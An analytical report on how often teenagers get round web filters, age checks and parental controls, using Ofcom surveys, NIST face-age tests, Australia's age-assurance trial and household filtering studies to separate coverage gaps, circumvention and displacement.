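# How well user-facing safety controls survive circumvention by the users they target

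## What these controls are and how their failure is counted

User-facing safety controls are features of a network, device or online service that limit what a particular person can reach or do there. Examples include web filters, age checks, parental controls and the "teen modes" of social media apps and chatbots. The person whose access the control limits is its target user, often a child or teenager. People rarely try to defeat their own spam filter, but target users may not want the control, and some teenagers do try to defeat age checks.

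These controls have spread quickly since governments began to require them. In the United Kingdom, the main child-safety duties of the Online Safety Act took effect in July 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, counted over 69 million completed age checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months (*Report on the use of age assurance*, 2026). People often argue about whether teenagers can get round such controls, and some plainly can. How much protection survives is harder to establish. It depends on how many teenagers try, what the others do instead, and how much of young people's time online the controls covered before anyone got round them.

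### Where the controls sit

A network or device filter checks each site or app a user requests against a list, or against categories such as pornography or gambling, and blocks the matches. A parent, school or broadband account holder turns it on and can turn it off, usually with a password. One filter can cover thousands of services, including those that don't check users' ages. To get around it, the target user needs the password, a connection or device outside the filter, or a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through an encrypted link to a server elsewhere.

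Service providers turn on age checks for users entering their service, often because a law requires it. Parents cannot turn these checks off, though they can complete them for a child. Age assurance is the general name for any method of establishing a user's age or age band. Methods range from self-declaration, where the user only has to tick a box or type a birth date, to estimating age from a face or matching a face to photo ID. UK law requires pornography services to use "highly effective" age assurance, which self-declaration cannot satisfy.

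Services place age checks at different points. On pornography sites, Ofcom distinguishes a front gate, which shows a blank page until the visitor passes the check, from gates that first show blurred images, clear images or the start of a video. Five of the nine social media services Ofcom examined required a check only when a user tried to open adult-only content. Most services in the wider sample of 32 did not routinely repeat the check. If a service stores the result with an account, anyone who later uses that account is treated as an adult.

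A target user can get past an entrance check with a false birth date, where the service accepts one, or with an account that an adult has already verified. The user can also try spoofing, which means passing the check with someone else's identity, an altered image or a false document, or location masking, which means using a VPN or similar tool to appear to be somewhere the control does not apply. The user can instead look for a service with no check.

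A parental control on an account is opt-in, so it does nothing until someone switches it on. Typically, a parent links their own account to the child's and then sets time limits, content levels or alerts. ChatGPT's parental controls work this way. The parent can switch the control off, and on some services the teenager can also end the link. The control is also account-level, so it does not cover the child's use of another account, device or service. The child can avoid it by using a second account or a friend's phone, which takes no technical skill.

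Finally, services apply protections by default to users they presume to be young. They may rely on the birth date the user gave or on age inference, which means guessing age from behaviour and account data without requiring the user to complete a check. (OpenAI calls its version age prediction.) Google and Bing, for example, move users they infer to be children to search settings with higher protections. A user who proves to be an adult can have the protections lifted. A teenager can try to escape them by claiming an adult birth date at sign-up, opening another account, or spoofing the check that a service offers to users who dispute its guess.

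Some children will not need to circumvent the control, because the age inference model classifies them as adults. The model also relies on behaviour, so it cannot classify a child until they have used the service for a while. Ofcom therefore expects services to protect everyone they have not yet determined to be an adult, whatever age the user declared. Four of the nine social media services in its sample used inference as their first layer, and Ofcom suspects that some of these models missed large numbers of children.

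### Coverage, circumvention, displacement

Coverage is the share of target users' exposure that occurs while a control is switched on and enforced. Hours are the simplest unit of exposure, though many sources count visits or people.

Suppose a 15-year-old spends ten hours a week in one app. If the parents never turned on the app's parental control, coverage is zero, but the teenager has not circumvented anything. The remedy is a setting on a parent's phone. If the law requires the app's owner to check ages and the owner does not, coverage is also zero, but the cause is noncompliance, meaning a service's failure to apply a control that the law requires. The remedy is a regulator's action against the company. If the check is in place and the teenager passes it with a borrowed document, the ten hours were covered and the teenager circumvented the control. The child sees the same things in all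 three cases, so a survey that measures only what children saw cannot distinguish between them.

Circumvention means getting past a control while staying on the same service, whether by giving a false birth date, spoofing, masking a location or using another account. Displacement means moving to another service that lacks the control. Cessation means giving up the restricted activity, which is what those who imposed the control wanted.

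One awkward case is a 16-year-old whom a face scan mistakes for an adult. The error counts against coverage because the teenager did nothing to defeat the check and the service did not enforce its limit on them.

Sites that don't comply with age-check rules leave a gap in coverage and also give displaced users somewhere to go. Ofcom found in June 2026 that 64 of the 100 most popular pornography services in the UK had age checks and 10 more blocked British visitors, which left 26 showing pornography to anyone. Children who already used those 26 sites were never covered, and children turned away by a check elsewhere can also go to them.

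Sources use these words in other ways, which matters when comparing their headline figures. In the body of its report, Ofcom tends to use "bypassing" for VPN use and "circumventing" for tricking the check itself, but its glossary puts VPN use, false ages and borrowed credentials all under "circumvention". Ofcom treats moving to a different site separately, as "user migration". BMG Research used different categories in *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 for the UK government. It found that 53% had deliberately picked a website, app or game to avoid a check or to face an easy one, and that 39% had got past a check directly. The chart for the 53% is titled "Age check circumvention by age", although much of what it counts is a choice between services. A newspaper could report either figure as the share of children who circumvent age checks.

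### The accounting formula

A small formula keeps these outcomes apart. Count all of the target users' exposure before the control as 1, and suppose that every hour of it was equally harmful. The control reaches a share *c*, and the rest, 1 − *c*, carries on as before. Of the covered exposure, a share *a* stops, a share *b* circumvents and a share *d* is displaced, so that *a* + *b* + *d* = 1. Let *q* be the harm per hour for circumventers and *r* the harm per hour on substitute services, both relative to the harm per hour before. Stopped hours do no harm. What remains is the uncovered part plus the covered part that found a way on:

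(1 − *c*) + *c*(*bq* + *dr*)

which rearranges to

**harm remaining = 1 − *c*(1 − *bq* − *dr*)**

In an invented case, a control covers 30% of exposure. Half of the covered exposure stops, 30% continues through circumvention and 20% moves to other services. If the exposure that continues or moves is as harmful as before, the remaining harm is 1 − 0.3 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.2) = 0.85, or 85% of the original. If the other services are instead two and a half times as harmful per hour, perhaps because nobody moderates them, 94% remains. Most of the benefit is then lost, although no more users circumvent the control. The table varies this example.

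| Invented case | *c* | *a* | *b* | *d* | *q* | *r* | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 85% |
| Substitutes are worse | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 | 94% |
| Substitutes are much worse | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.5 | 100% |
| Nobody can circumvent | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| Everyone covered stops | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 70% |
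| Coverage doubles | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 70% |

In the last two rows, a flawless control at 30% coverage removes 30% of the harm, the same as a control that fails half the time at 60% coverage. Engineers who harden a check are working on *b*, and even complete success there removes little harm if few families have switched the control on. The "much worse" row marks the break-even point, where *bq* + *dr* equals 1. Above 1, the control does net harm, and extending its coverage increases that harm.

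The formula is only a method of counting, and it relies on simplifications. If careful parents are the ones who switch controls on, the covered hours may already have been safer than the uncovered ones, and *c* overstates what the control can achieve. Someone who moves to a substitute and spends half as long there counts as half displaced and half stopped. Also, *q* is not always 1. For example, a 14-year-old who has claimed to be 25 may lose every other protection that the service gives to minors, which pushes *q* above 1.

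The terms are hard to measure because most data don't separate them. Ofcom gave three likely reasons for falling traffic to pornography sites with age checks: people moved to sites without checks, used fewer sites, or used VPNs that the traffic data missed. These correspond roughly to *d*, *a* and *b*, and the fall in traffic is the same whichever dominates.

A well-designed survey question can separate these outcomes. In Ofcom's *Proving Age to Access Online Pornography* (2026), a YouGov survey of pornography users aged 16 and over, respondents said what they did the last time a site asked them to prove their age. They could answer that they completed the check, left and did not look elsewhere, left and tried a site without a check, or got in some other way. The published tables also combine everyone who left the site into one total, which merges cessation (the best outcome) with displacement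 (possibly the worst). The question went only to people who had proved their age at some point, so it misses anyone who has always avoided doing so.

### Why displacement is neither automatic nor total

If everyone a control stopped went elsewhere, *a* would be zero and controls would achieve little. Criminologists have argued over this for decades, because critics raised the same objection to locks, fences and street lighting. These are forms of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to change the offender's character. Under the view that opponents call hydraulic, people's dispositions fix the amount of crime, so preventing it in one place moves it to another.

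The evidence is against the hydraulic view. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures and found signs of displacement in 26% of the observations and of the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the measure's target, in 27%. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to compare sizes, any displacement to nearby areas tended to be smaller than the original gain. Later reviews of policing focused on small areas, by Bowers and colleagues in 2011 and Anthony Braga and colleagues in 2012, also found that benefits were at least as likely to spread as crime was to move. These reviews drew partly on the same evaluations, so their findings are not fully independent.

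The usual explanation is that an offender who loses an easy target has to find another, learn its risks and decide whether the gain is still worth the trouble. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, 43% said that they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. The rest would not, and some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and went home. The European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN) calls this outcome "the ceasing of crime" in *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) and expects it of many offenders who lose an easy target.

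Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* attributes the spread of benefits to offenders being unsure how far the added risk extends and overestimating how much less rewarding particular crimes have become. Something similar could happen online if a teenager who meets two age checks assumes that every site now has one. The formula holds uncovered exposure constant, so it would understate the benefit of any control that discouraged people outside its reach.

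None of this gives a value for *d*, the share of exposure that moved, because the 26% is the share of observations in which researchers saw signs of displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police in the United States, explains that two reviewers coded 574 separate inspections for evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and advises readers to treat the results as a general guide. Most of the research also concerns movement to neighbouring streets over short periods. Researchers have done much less work on switches of method or type of offence, which are closer to what a teenager does when changing apps.

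The analogy is weakest on distance, because a burglar has to travel to an unfamiliar neighbourhood, while a web user can find a substitute site with one search. The theory still suggests where displacement should be high. Pornography sites are largely interchangeable, and Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement: Pornography services* (2026) estimates that around 20,000 are in use from the UK, so users can easily switch. Teenagers lose more by leaving a social network, because their friends are on it, so circumvention should tempt them more than moving elsewhere.

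Criminologists also ask whether the new activity is better or worse than the old. Robert Barr and Ken Pease proposed in 1990 that displacement is benign when offenders turn to something less serious, and malign when the result is worse than before. In the formula, *r* is below 1 for benign displacement and above 1 for malign displacement.

### Casual and determined users

Some teenagers are casual users, who use what is easily available and stop when a control makes that tiresome. Others are determined enough to spend time, borrow a document or learn to use a tool to get around the control. Which type a teenager is depends partly on the situation. A 15-year-old may be casual about gambling sites but determined to use the app where their friends are.

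Averages obscure the determined users because most sources count people, while harm tends to increase with time spent. Suppose that 90 teenagers each spend one hour a month on a restricted service and ten others each spend 21 hours, for a total of 300 hours. A control that stops all of the first group and none of the second has stopped 90% of the users but left 70% of the exposure. In the formula, *a* is therefore 0.3, although counting users would give 0.9.

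Real data show a similar concentration. Ofcom tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, and 54 of them visited a pornography service. A tenth of those visitors accounted for 78% of the time spent. One child accounted for more than half of all the time, so Ofcom excluded that child from its aggregate figures and described the case separately. Visitors averaged 26 minutes in the month without that child and 68 minutes with the child included. The lower average better describes the typical visitor, while the higher one better reflects the total exposure that a control would have to reduce.

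Determined users are also easier to miss in the data. On iPhones and iPads, turning on a personal VPN switched off the software Ofcom was using to track the children, so some of the children most likely to evade a control could go unrecorded while doing so. Ofcom believes that "some determined children" are getting past age checks, but says its samples are too small to tell how many.

Selection also distorts comparisons over time. In the invented example, the average user spent three hours a month on the service before the control, and the average remaining user spends 21 hours after it. The average rose only because light users left. A researcher who interviews only the people still on the service, or only those who use VPNs, will meet heavier and more motivated users than before and may blame the control for creating them. The opposite mistake is to assume that those who remain will respond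 like those who stopped. Those who stopped did so because the activity mattered less to them, so a stricter check may not work as well on the rest.

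## Laboratory tests of web filters and age checks

Laboratory tests avoid these selection problems because no target users take part. Researchers run a control on a fixed set of websites or photographs and count its mistakes. The results show how well the control works when it is switched on and nobody is trying to defeat it. In the formula, most of these mistakes lower *c*.

### How a filter decides

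A web filter checks addresses against a blocklist, a list of forbidden addresses that vendors compile and update, usually sorting the sites into categories. Some filters also analyse each page as the user requests it. They score its words, images and links for signs of a forbidden subject, and block the page if it scores above a set threshold.

A filter underblocks when it lets through something it should block, and overblocks when it blocks something it should allow. A blocklist underblocks new and obscure sites that its vendor has not found yet. Page analysis can catch those sites, but it may also block a page about breast cancer because the page shares words with pornography. Stricter settings generally reduce underblocking and increase overblocking.

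Caroline Richardson and colleagues measured this trade-off in a 2002 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, published while the US Supreme Court was considering a challenge to mandatory library filters. They simulated teenagers' searches for health information and for pornography, then ran the results through seven filtering products at up to three settings. The table gives averages across the products.

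| Setting | Pornography sites blocked | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

*See No Evil* (2002), a study by the health policy foundation KFF, found that moving filters from their loosest setting to their strictest raised the share of pornography blocked by four percentage points and the share of health sites blocked by about 23. It concluded that filters could block pornography without seriously impeding health searches, provided they were not set to their most restrictive level.

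Blocking 87% of pornography sites is less protective than it sounds, because a teenager can try more than one site. If a filter missed the other 13% at random, someone who tried ten sites would have a 75% chance of finding at least one that opened. Misses are unlikely to be random, since vendors tend to list popular sites first. The chance would therefore be lower than 75% for a casual user who knows only the famous sites and higher for a determined one who searches for obscure sites.

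The 2002 figures are out of date. In comparable tests during the 2010s, the European Commission's SIP-Bench programme found that parental control tools blocked pornography more reliably than other harmful material and performed poorly on content that users had uploaded to shared platforms. Encryption has made such content harder for network filters to handle, because a filter on a broadband line can usually detect which site someone visits but not which page. It therefore has to allow or block a social network as a whole.

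### How active age checks work

In an active age check, unlike in age inference, the user provides evidence of age. For facial age estimation, the user takes a selfie, and software trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the user's age from it. The software does not need to identify the user, and the service can delete the photo once it has the estimate.

In photo ID matching, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, and the software looks for signs of forgery, reads the birth date and compares the portrait with a selfie. The birth date on a genuine document is exact, so the errors come from good forgeries and from mistaken face matches, such as when the software accepts a teenager using an older sibling's licence.

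Other methods use records that someone else already holds. A mobile operator check relies on whether the phone company has lifted the adult-content block on a number, and email-based estimation relies on which other services someone has used the same address for. Both work only if the phone or email account is the user's own. On the pornography services that Ofcom examined, facial age estimation made up 68% of completed checks between July and November 2025, while email and mobile operator checks made up 12% each.

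Services can add two safeguards. Liveness detection tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photo, a mask or a recorded video. A challenge age is a pass mark set above the legal limit, an idea borrowed from shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID. If the legal limit is 18 and the challenge age is 25, the software passes only people it estimates to be 25 or older, and everyone else needs a second check, such as photo ID matching.

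### Why the threshold matters

Suppose the software's estimates are normally distributed around the true age, with a standard deviation of 3 years. A 17-year-old passes a threshold of 18 if the software overestimates by at least one year (a third of a standard deviation), which happens about 37% of the time. The same teenager passes a challenge age of 25 only if the software overestimates by at least eight years (2.67 standard deviations), which happens about 0.4% of the time.

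Retries weaken the lower threshold further. A single try at 18 fails 63% of the time, so five independent tries would succeed about 90% of the time (1 − 0.63⁵). At a challenge age of 25, five tries would succeed about 2% of the time.

Real software does worse than this at the higher threshold. The main public evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs an ongoing evaluation with no end date. Each developer can submit new software every four months. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran the submissions on about 11 million photographs from US visa and immigration offices, border crossings and police arrests. They had results for 33 algorithms by the August 2025 update.

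The average error for people aged 18 to 24 in photographs from immigration offices ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 years for the worst. Accuracy also varied with the set of photographs. One algorithm from the developer ROC was wrong by an average of 2.2 years on police mugshots and 3.5 years on border photographs, which officers take quickly with webcams. The people in the two sets also differ, so image quality may not explain the whole gap.

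Hanaoka and colleagues report false positive rates, the share of people under the age limit whom the software places at or above the challenge age. These rates show how often the software makes overestimates large enough to let a child through, which an average error doesn't show. The table lists the study's results next to the invented example.

| True age | Example: one try at 18 | Example: five independent tries at 18 | Example: one try at 25 | Hanaoka and colleagues: one photo at 25, best to worst algorithm |
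|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9% | 38% | 0.01% | 0.1% to 25% |
| 15 | 16% | 58% | 0.04% | 0.4% to 34% |
| 16 | 25% | 77% | 0.1% | 0.8% to 44% |
| 17 | 37% | 90% | 0.4% | 1.9% to 52% |

For 17-year-olds, the median algorithm let through about 8%, roughly twenty times the rate in the example, and the best let through five times the example's rate. The example's standard deviation of 3 years implies an average error of 2.4 years, which is close to what the best algorithms achieved on these photographs. The gap therefore more likely arises because large overestimates are more common than a normal curve allows.

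Those overestimates are more common for some groups than others. One algorithm from the developer Innovatrics passed about 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, but none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. Most of the algorithms had higher false positive rates for girls than for boys. A single overall rate can therefore overstate the protection some teenagers get.

A higher challenge age reduces these errors but inconveniences more adults. Idemia's algorithm, which had the lowest error rate for 17-year-olds, let through 1.9% of them at a challenge age of 25 and 0.7% at 28. The share of adults it would send to a second check rose from 14% to 19%. Newer software has continued to improve, and in May 2026 the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25 was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update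 show demographic, accuracy gains*.

### Why retries are not independent

The 90% figure assumes that the errors on each try are independent, but part of the error is specific to the person and recurs across tries. Hanaoka and colleagues tested this with 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who has photographed himself every day since 2000. They describe six algorithms that overestimated his age in nearly every photograph, often by around five years and for the whole period. The estimates also varied from day to day, although he used much the same pose each time.

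Suppose the example includes both a fixed error for each person, with a standard deviation of 2.6 years across people, and a new error on each attempt, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The combined standard deviation is still 3 years. A 17-year-old still passes the 18 threshold on a single try 37% of the time, but at least one of five tries now succeeds about 60% of the time.

The split is invented, but the pattern should hold more widely. Retries help mainly teenagers near the threshold. Those the software consistently estimates as older will probably pass at once, and those it estimates as younger may never pass. Retries matter in practice because some platforms have allowed them under Australia's under-16 account ban.

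### The Australian trial

Before the ban took effect in December 2025, the Australian government commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial. The Age Check Certification Scheme, which certifies age-assurance products, ran it. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, including document checks, age estimation from physical features and hand movements, and age inference. In *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*, ministers described the technology as effective in protecting young people from age-inappropriate content.

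The effectiveness of face scanning depends on how close a child is to the age limit. In preliminary results from Australia's trial, face-scanning tools came within 18 months of the true age 85% of the time, according to Particle News' *Australias age assurance trial finds tech viable*, a summary of news coverage. If those errors were normally distributed around the true age, their standard deviation would be about one year, and a 15-year-old would pass a limit of 16 roughly one time in six. The error is smaller than NIST found for young adults. The two tests used different people and conditions, but Hanaoka and colleagues also found that software estimates children's ages more accurately than adults'.

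The trial's findings were more qualified than the government's announcement. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D*, which covers age estimation, reported that accuracy varied in poor conditions and that the underrepresentation of Indigenous people remained a challenge. *The Guardian* later reanalysed the data and questioned the trial's claims about bias. A spokesperson for eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, said in Biometric Update's *Age assurance trials statement on bias called into question in data analysis* that further training was important for the 13-to-15 age range, where errors matter most under a limit of 16.

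John Pane, who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, had already resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over concerns about how the preliminary report and its press release presented the results. In *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released*, the group wrote that the evidence contradicted some of the trial's earlier claims. Neither the group, which campaigns on privacy, nor the certification scheme, which has a stake in the industry, is disinterested.

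### Spoofing and missing safeguards

Hanaoka and colleagues excluded disguises, cosmetics and other attempts to deceive the camera from their test, and used stored images rather than live sessions. Their accuracy results therefore do not show how well an age check works when users try to deceive it. In 2023, NIST separately tested software designed to detect spoofs from the traces they leave in ordinary images. None of the algorithms caught every type of attack.

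The Australian trial found that vendors were working against spoofing and against injection attacks, which feed false video to the software in place of the camera's. This finding does not measure how often attacks succeed.

The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), the trade body for companies that sell age checks, told Ofcom that some users had tried fake driving licences and avatars from computer games. It said such attacks typically succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened key safeguards. This is plausible because a check without liveness detection is poor at rejecting still images. But AVPA's members have an interest in blaming the services that buy their products, and a vendor could give the same explanation after almost any successful attack.

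Even if AVPA is right, some of the age checks that teenagers face lack the safeguards. All five social media services with active checks in Ofcom's sample offered facial age estimation, but four of them ran it without a challenge age. Among the pornography services that used facial age estimation, all but two applied a challenge age. Ofcom also found that some services using facial estimation or photo ID matching had no liveness detection.

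Without a challenge age, a teenager just under the age limit may not need to spoof the check. In the example, more than a third of 17-year-olds would pass on the first attempt with their own faces. NIST's results for a challenge age of 25 would therefore overstate the protection on those four services, even if the services used the best software available.

### Borrowed adults and shared accounts

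Laboratory tests miss cases in which a child gets past an age check even though the software judges age correctly. A parent or older sibling may complete the check for the child, or the child may use an adult's verified account. In its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026*, Ofcom concluded that no single method eliminates the risk of circumvention, and argued for further layers of protection in app stores, operating systems and devices.

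Teenagers who get an adult to complete an age check for them can easily outnumber those who get through because of the software errors that laboratories measure. Suppose 1,000 17-year-olds face a check that wrongly passes 2% of them, and another 5% find an adult to complete it. Software errors let in 20 teenagers, and adults let in 50. If the vendor halved its error rate, the check would keep out ten more teenagers, but the 50 who had an adult's help would still get in.

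Laboratory tests cannot measure how many users would try to get in, how many would give up, or how many would leave for a service with no check. To combine error rates across ages, Hanaoka and colleagues had to assume what share of each age group would try. For illustration, they chose 60% of 17-year-olds and 1.1% of 13-year-olds. They call their model ad hoc and note that refining it would require sociological study.

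## Households with and without filters and parental controls

Household surveys include the people whom laboratory tests leave out. Researchers ask parents whether they use a filter or parental control, ask their children what they have seen, and compare households with and without these controls. If a control protects children in ordinary use, those who have it should report fewer bad experiences. The comparison reflects all the ways a control can fail, including sites the filter misses, children who get around it and time spent on devices it doesn't cover, but it does not show which of these happened. Because parents decide whether to filter, the two groups of families also differ in other ways.

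### Bad experiences in filtered and unfiltered homes

*Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash, 2017) used interviews from a 2015 Ofcom survey of British 12- to 15-year-olds and their parents or carers. The paper's sample size of 1,030 counts interviews, one with an adolescent and one with an adult in each of 515 households. When asked about the home filters that broadband providers offer, 115 of the adults said they used one, 277 said they did not and 123 did not know.

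The adolescents answered questions about seven kinds of bad experience in the past year. Two involved content: sexual material that made them uncomfortable, and frightening videos or comments. The other five were impersonation, misuse of a password, being cheated out of money, contact from a stranger who wanted to be friends, and pressure to send photos or information. In the main comparison, 24 of 108 adolescents in homes with filters (22%) reported at least one such experience, compared with 38 of 264 in homes without them (14%).

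Reuters reported the opposite result in Cohen's *Children with filtering software on their home computers* (2017), which gives the rate of bad experiences as 17% with filters and 22% without. The table in the original paper contradicts this, as does the small positive correlation the paper reports between filtering and bad experiences. The 17% may come from misreading that table, in which 62 of all 372 adolescents (17%) had had a bad experience.

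The gap in the table could be due to chance. If filters made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise about 7% of the time, slightly above the conventional 5% threshold. Przybylski and Nash also computed Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. For having any bad experience, the data fitted "no difference" 1.4 times as well as the alternative, which they classed as equivocal. The factor was highest, at 12, for impersonation, but a filter that blocks websites would be unlikely to stop someone from impersonating a teenager. Their conclusion that they had "convincing evidence" against filters is stronger than these results justify.

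The study had very little data on the outcome closest to a filter's purpose, which was seeing sexual material that made the adolescent uncomfortable. Five adolescents in each group had seen such material. At the unfiltered rate, about two of the 108 in filtered homes would have seen it, and a perfect filter would have lowered that to zero. A survey of this size cannot reliably tell two from zero. Even for all seven experiences together, a filter would have had to cut the rate by about two-thirds, from 14% to 5%, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

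### How many households must filter to spare one child

The second paper, Przybylski and Nash's *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), covered only sexual material and had larger samples. Its first part reanalysed a 2010 survey of children aged 11 to 16 in 25 countries, nearly all in the European Union. The survey had usable answers from 13,176 pairs of children and carers. Interviewers asked the carers whether they blocked or filtered some types of website. The children filled in a paper questionnaire about the past year and sealed it in an envelope, which should have made them more candid than an interview would.

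Children in filtered homes had seen less. To judge whether the difference mattered, Przybylski and Nash borrowed a measure from medicine, the number of patients a doctor must treat for one to benefit. Here it is the number of households that must filter for one child to avoid seeing the material over a year:

**households needed = 1 ÷ (share exposed without a filter − share exposed with one)**

For nudity, the shares were 17.3% without filtering and 11.6% with it. Filtering 100 households would therefore spare between five and six children, or one child for every 17 households. The table gives the other results, and its last column shows a hypothetical filter that blocked everything.

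| Material seen in the past year | Without a filter | With a filter | Households needed | Households needed if the filter were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 17.3% | 11.6% | 17 | 6 |
| People having sex | 12.8% | 8.6% | 24 | 8 |
| Someone's "private parts" | 11.8% | 8.0% | 26 | 8 |
| Violent sex | 3.7% | 2.4% | 77 | 27 |
| Any of these | 23.2% | 16.5% | 15 | 4 |

The often-quoted range of 17 to 77 households comes from the first four rows. Przybylski and Nash would call a filter practically useful only if the number was below ten. The number depends as much on how common the material is as on how well the filter works. Only 3.7% of children in unfiltered homes had seen violent sex, so even a perfect filter would have needed 27 households and could not have met the under-ten standard.

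The Oxford Internet Institute's press release *Parental controls ineffective at preventing teens from seeing pornography, new research finds* (2018) restated the result, saying that more than 99.5% of whether a young person saw sexual material had to do with factors other than filtering. This figure describes statistical variation and makes the difference sound smaller than it was. Children in filtered homes were 29% less likely to have seen any of the four kinds of material. Even a perfect filter in those homes would have accounted for only about 7% of the variation.

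The 29% figure is also too generous to filters because it doesn't account for age. Parents are more likely to use filters for younger children, who see less sexual material with or without one. In the 2010 survey, 29% of 11-year-olds had a filter and 7.5% had seen sexual material, compared with 15% and 35% of 16-year-olds. Przybylski and Nash did not adjust for age when they compared children with and without filters. If filters had no effect and each age group were the same size, age alone would have produced a gap in exposure of about three percentage points. The actual gap was 6.7 points, so age could explain nearly half of it. The remainder would mean that about 28 households had to use a filter to spare one child.

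### The British follow-up

For the second part of the paper, Przybylski and Nash preregistered their analysis, publishing the plan before collecting the data so that they could not later choose the test with the most striking result. They surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their carers in 2018. By then, broadband and mobile providers were switching filters on by default for new customers, and 49% of the carers said they used one.

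This time, 39% of teenagers in filtered and unfiltered homes alike had seen some of the material in the previous six months. Those in filtered homes were more likely to have seen violent pornography (14%, compared with 7% in unfiltered homes). Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, though it was one of five overlapping comparisons.

Przybylski and Nash concluded that filters were "entirely ineffective", but their data don't rule out a small effect. For exposure to any sexual material, the data are compatible with a true difference of about six percentage points in either direction. A ten-point reduction, the size they had hoped for, is therefore very unlikely, but a reduction of three or four points is well within the margin of error. The European result shrinks to about that size after a rough adjustment for age. The study had a good chance of detecting a ten-point effect but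 only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting a three-point one.

The two parts of the paper therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. The British sample covered only a two-year age range, which removes most of the advantage that including younger children gave filters in the European data. The remaining benefit in both parts is between zero and a few percentage points.

### Why a filter might make so little difference

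The 2017 data allow a crude test of the obvious explanation, which is circumvention. In that survey, 49 of the 515 adolescents said they knew how to switch off a filter. If circumvention by teenagers like them were masking a real benefit, filters should have protected the others. But among the others, 22% of those in filtered homes reported a bad experience, compared with 13% in unfiltered homes. Among those who knew how, the rate was 25% in both groups. The test is weak, because only 12 of those who knew how lived in filtered homes and knowing how to disable a filter is different from doing it, but it doesn't support the idea that technically skilled teenagers explain the result. Nash made the same point in an interview, Oxford Internet Institute's *Internet Filtering* (2017), and thought it a bigger problem that so much of children's internet use happened outside the home. She mentioned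 friends' wifi, public wifi and files that children send each other directly.

Those are gaps in coverage rather than circumvention. Heritage Foundation (2025), a US think tank that wants parents to have more than filtering software, likewise lists unfiltered devices separately from filters that children disable. The number of devices has grown since the Oxford studies. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) found that 78% of British children aged 8 to 17 had their own mobile phone. More than half went online with a tablet, and more than half with a games console. Children aged 8 to 14 spent an average of 3 hours 36 minutes a day online, including 1 hour 59 minutes on social media and video-sharing services. A parent who lets those services through the home filter leaves more than half of an average child's time online unfiltered.

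Some parents also give the wrong answer about their filter. Nearly a quarter of the adults in the 2015 survey did not know whether they had one. In 2018 only 5% chose "don't know", although default filters had made it easier to have one without realising. If one answer in five was wrong in each group, some families would be counted in the wrong group, and a true gap of ten points would be measured as six.

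Parents who install filters because their child had a bad experience online distort the comparison more seriously. Ofcom (2025) asked parents what they did after their child told them about something scary or upsetting online, and 34% said they set up filters or parental controls, up from 23% the year before. In a survey about the past year, these homes would count as having both a filter and a bad experience, which makes filters look less effective even though the experience came first.

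The distortion can be large. Suppose that none of 1,000 households has a filter at the start of a year, and that the child in 200 of them sees something upsetting. If 34% of those 200 families then install a filter, and 10% of the other 800 do so for unrelated reasons, 148 households have one by the end of the year. In 68 of them (46%), the child has seen something upsetting, compared with 15% of households without a filter. The filters look harmful, although every upsetting experience in those homes happened before the filter was installed. A similar effect may explain the 2018 result for violent pornography.

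The outcome measure also does not capture some benefits, because all these surveys asked whether a child had seen something at least once. A teenager who comes across pornography twice in six months with a filter, instead of ten times without one, still answers yes, so the survey records no change even though exposure has fallen by 80%.

None of these explanations shows that filters work, but together they mean that a finding of no difference is weak evidence of how many teenagers defeat filters. Przybylski and Nash called for a randomised trial, which would assign filters to families by chance, and for software that records whether the filter was on and what the child saw.

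### What the wider research adds

*Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* (Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone, 2023) reviews 40 studies published between 2010 and early 2021 on parental controls, from web filters to apps that limit screen time. Of the 30 studies that reported an outcome, 17 found a benefit, 12 found no change, 8 found harm such as family conflict or distrust, and 6 found that the controls restricted useful activities. Some studies are counted in more than one group.

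Przybylski and Nash's 2018 paper counts on both sides of the tally, once for its European data and once for its British data. The "no change" group also includes findings that favor controls, such as a US survey that found no sign of parental controls limiting what children did online. The tally therefore does not amount to 17 studies for controls and 12 against. The benefits that studies found were generally small.

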